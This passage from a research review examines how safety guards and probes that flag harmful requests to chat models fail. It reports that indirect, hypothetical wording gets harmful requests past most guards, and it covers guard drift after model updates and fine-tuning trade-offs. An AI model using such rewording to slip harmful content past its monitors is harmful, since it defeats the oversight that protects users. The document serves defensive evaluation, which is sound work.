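A validation score is an average over the examples a developer has collected. If one kind of harmful request is rare among them, the guard can miss nearly all requests of that kind and still score well. The score can also go out of date, because developers update the models that guards depend on and users change what they ask.

### Harmful requests in indirect wording

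Flagging a request that the chat model would have refused anyway adds little protection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measured how many harmful requests guards catch among those the chat model answers.

He took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a language model rewrite them so that each existed in three wordings. The indirect version only implies the aim, for example through a hypothetical. The direct version states the aim plainly, and the blunt version also states the bad intent. Two judge models checked that all three versions requested the same thing. Two people reviewed 100 of the sets and agreed that they did in 97 and 100 cases respectively, though they often couldn't tell whether the direct or the blunt version was blunter.

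The chat model, Gemma 4 31B, got eight tries at each version. It answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Karne then tested guards on the same requests, with each guard's threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, among the 340 that Gemma answered |
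|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |
| Linear probe on Gemma | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Attention probe on Gemma | 99% | 45% | 22% |

This weakness is hard to see in the original collections because only 14 of their 647 requests were indirect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct versions. If it flags the original requests at the same rates as other requests with the same kind of wording, it catches about 84% of the originals.

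Lowering the threshold helps some guards more than others. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded indirectly. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of the indirect versions, and still missed 272 after Karne lowered its threshold until it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. It ranks indirect requests poorly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.99 on blunt ones. WildGuard has a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on indirect requests, and the same change cut its misses from 177 to 39. But flagging 10% of ordinary prompts is far too much for most products.

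Gemma's answers suggest that the indirect requests are still harmful and that it should not have answered them. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 86% of the 344, both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

Combining guards helped little. At the same total false positive rate, only one of 21 pairs did better than the best single guard, missing 133 of the 344 requests instead of 153. Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier, so the overlap between two guards' mistakes seems to depend on the guards and the attacks.

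To find out what Qwen3Guard responds to, Karne measured the average change in its hidden states when requests are worded bluntly instead of indirectly. He then added half of that change to the hidden states of other indirect requests, without changing their text, and the share flagged rose from 26% to 91%. When he used a change measured only on harmless prompts, the share rose to 70%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The guard apparently treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, although Karne ran this experiment on only one guard.

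### Training examples that fix one gap and open another

Karne next fine-tuned two guards with LoRA, using 450 of the requests for training and the rest for testing. Half the examples in every training set were harmful, and he reset each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. In the table, recall is measured on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma had answered, and the false positive rate is measured on harmless prompts that a language model had rewritten in indirect wording.

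| Training data | Llama Guard 3: recall | Llama Guard 3: false positive rate | Qwen3Guard: recall | Qwen3Guard: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 4.8% | 0.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts | 40.6% | 0.1% | 42.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 99.0% | 38.3% | 97.8% | 16.1% |
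| Harmful and harmless prompts, both in three wordings | 90.5% | 1.3% | 88.9% | 1.1% |

When trained on harmful requests in all three wordings, both guards caught almost all harmful requests. But indirect wording appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the guards learned to treat it as a sign of harm. This problem did not show up in the usual false positive rate, because both guards still flagged only about 1% of harmless prompts in their original wording. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings to the training data removed most of the false flags but lowered recall by about nine points.

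The opposite mistake can make a guard miss almost all harmful content. Developers often try to reduce false flags by training on harmless prompts that look harmful. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench to the training data in the table's second row, Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 42.2% to 3.5%. Half of the training examples were still harmful, so a shortage of harmful examples wasn't the cause. Most of the OR-Bench prompts are indirect and touch on harmful subjects, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

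Fine-tuning also made the guards more sensitive to alarming words. Even when the training data included harmless prompts in all three wordings, Llama Guard 3 flagged 29.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 1.6%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 9.4%, up from 0.4%. Karne reduced these rates to 13.3% and 4.8% by adding harmless training prompts that contain alarming words, again in three wordings, and by penalizing the guards for moving harmless prompts' scores away from the original guards' scores. Recall stayed about the same.

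The gains in the table are probably larger than a developer would get on real traffic, because the same procedure produced the training and test rewrites. On 24 other collections of harmful prompts, training with both kinds of rewrites raised average recall from 44% to 55% for Qwen3Guard and from 30% to 44% for Llama Guard 3.

### A classifier whose underlying model has changed

When a developer updates the chat model, a probe or classification head attached to it may no longer fit the model's hidden states. A guard that runs as a separate model avoids this problem because its own hidden states don't change.

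Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how much change such a classifier can tolerate. They fitted a linear classifier to embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Each embedding was the hidden state of the comment's last token, scaled to length 1. They then shifted the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier.

ROC-AUC fell from 0.90 to about 0.51, which is close to guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a developer who monitored only confidence might not have noticed the failure. Confidence can stay high because a shift that turns a logit of 3 into −3 makes the answer wrong but leaves its confidence unchanged.

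However, Sahoo and colleagues simulated the shifts by adding random noise to the embeddings, adding one fixed vector to all of them, or rotating them. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of real shifts as an open question.

The noise was also much larger than the paper suggests. According to its formula, each of an embedding's 896 coordinates gets separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. That turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, whereas the paper describes a turn of about 1 degree.

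Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse for the fixed vector, which is harder to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes every logit by the same amount, so the comments should stay in almost the same order and ROC-AUC should barely change. Perhaps their software processed the shifted embeddings differently from the original ones. I wouldn't use their figures to decide how large an update is safe.

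Experiments with real models show much smaller losses. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes probes that detect who wrote a text, trained on a base model and tested on its further-trained version, or the reverse. It measures performance by *d′*, the distance between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Averaged across models, moving the probe lowered *d′* by at most 0.15. If *d′* starts at 2 and the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would lower ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.90. The largest drop for any one model and layer was 0.54, which would lower ROC-AUC to 0.85. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes also carry over to distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs.

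These results don't guarantee that a harm probe will still work after an update. Probes for authorship may carry over more easily than probes for harm, and the small losses apply to hidden states within the text, while many guards use the position just before the answer. At that position, even probes trained on the updated model found less information about authorship on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families. Running the same labeled examples through the system before and after an update would reveal a loss that the confidence scores don't show.

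### Probes that learn the form of a prompt

Probes can also fail when the underlying model stays the same. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from Alpaca's everyday instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful prompts.

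Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harm. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. After GPT-4o rephrased the sentences, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

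The training data probably explain much of this. The researchers used at most 500 prompts from each collection, and every prompt in the harmful collection's style was harmful. So a probe could reach nearly perfect accuracy from style alone, just as Karne's guards learned to rely on indirect wording. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate on most of the same pairs.

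Karne trained probes on a more varied set of 3,000 prompts from WildGuard's training data. The probes flagged 94% and 99% of the blunt requests, even though these came from other collections, including HarmBench. The chat model was also different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that a probe can recognize harmful requests from new sources.

#### What happens when the same models are asked directly

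Wang and colleagues also asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe. The models were 96.5% to 99.8% accurate on HarmBench and AdvBench, where probes on the same three models had caught 2% to 43% of the prompts. The models also judged at least 99.8% of the prompts from Alpaca and Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, to be safe.

This is good evidence for asking the model directly rather than using a probe trained on a few hundred prompts from two sources. But the researchers didn't ask the models about the sentences with replaced words or about XSTest, the two tests that showed the probes relying on surface cues. They asked only about sets that pair openly harmful requests with everyday ones, which a model could also tell apart by surface cues.

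Other results favour guards that produce a verdict, but less clearly. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the four text guards in Karne's study flagged at most 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts before any further training. A prompted model also made far fewer false flags than Alderete and colleagues' small trained guards. But on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the text guards' recall ranged from 4% to 55%, compared with 21% and 22% for the two probes. Llama Guard 3 did worse than both probes, and Qwen3Guard did only slightly better.

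gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest recall, and it is also the closest of the four to a chat model with a written policy. But its scores were so extreme that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs at the chosen threshold, and Karne had to take the majority of three runs.

### Adapting a guard to new traffic

When traffic changes, a developer may fine-tune the guard on recent examples. As described earlier, one guard stopped giving usable verdicts after being fine-tuned on only harmless data. Adding new harmful content can instead make a guard flag too much.

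Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, first try to avoid fine-tuning by training two small probes on the guard's hidden states to estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict is always a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is always a false flag. The system reverses a verdict when its estimated chance of being wrong is above 50%.

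Across three guards and two datasets, probes that used hidden states caught 29% to 81% of the harmful exchanges that the guards had missed. Probes that used only words and short phrases from the text caught 7% to 56%, and did worse in all six cases. Hidden states therefore gave the probes information that surface features didn't. However, the probes' task was to find a guard's mistakes, not to detect harm directly.

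The researchers then simulated changing traffic by gradually adding a new category of harmful content to exchanges checked by Llama Guard 3. They ran 100 simulations across ten categories. Retraining the probes on up to 1,200 labeled exchanges restored performance in 79 cases. In one disinformation case where retraining had failed, they tried fine-tuning the guard itself, using 480 labeled exchanges and five random seeds.

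A system passed if its recall was at least 76.1% and its false positive rate was at most 6.9%. Each limit is five percentage points worse than the value before the traffic changed. The table shows the results on two test sets.

| System | Recall, 300 exchanges | False positive rate, 300 exchanges | Recall, 2,820 exchanges | False positive rate, 2,820 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 72.3% | 3.2% | 76.4% | 4.7% |
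| Original guard with retrained probes | 74.5% | 1.2% | 78.4% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned guard | 74.5–80.9% | 4.7–5.5% | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% |
| Fine-tuned guard with retrained probes | 76.6% | 1.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% |

On the larger test set, the fine-tuned guard exceeded the limit on false flags in four of five runs. Balanced accuracy would have hidden this, since it rose from 85.8% to 87.5% on a slightly larger pool that includes that test set. It rose because recall improved more than the false positive rate worsened. In the running example, the same change would catch about 23 more harmful exchanges but raise about 271 more false flags. A threshold higher than the 50% used here might have brought the guard back under the limit.

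The smaller test set gave the opposite result: the original guard failed and the fine-tuned guard passed in four of five runs. The set contained only 47 harmful exchanges, so missing one lowered recall by more than two percentage points. A developer who relied on this set would have replaced a guard that met the standard with one that usually didn't.

Retraining the probes after fine-tuning brought false flags back under the limit in all five runs on the larger set. But when Sandoval and Topcu retrained the probes on the original guard instead, the false positive rate was the same and recall was less than one percentage point lower.
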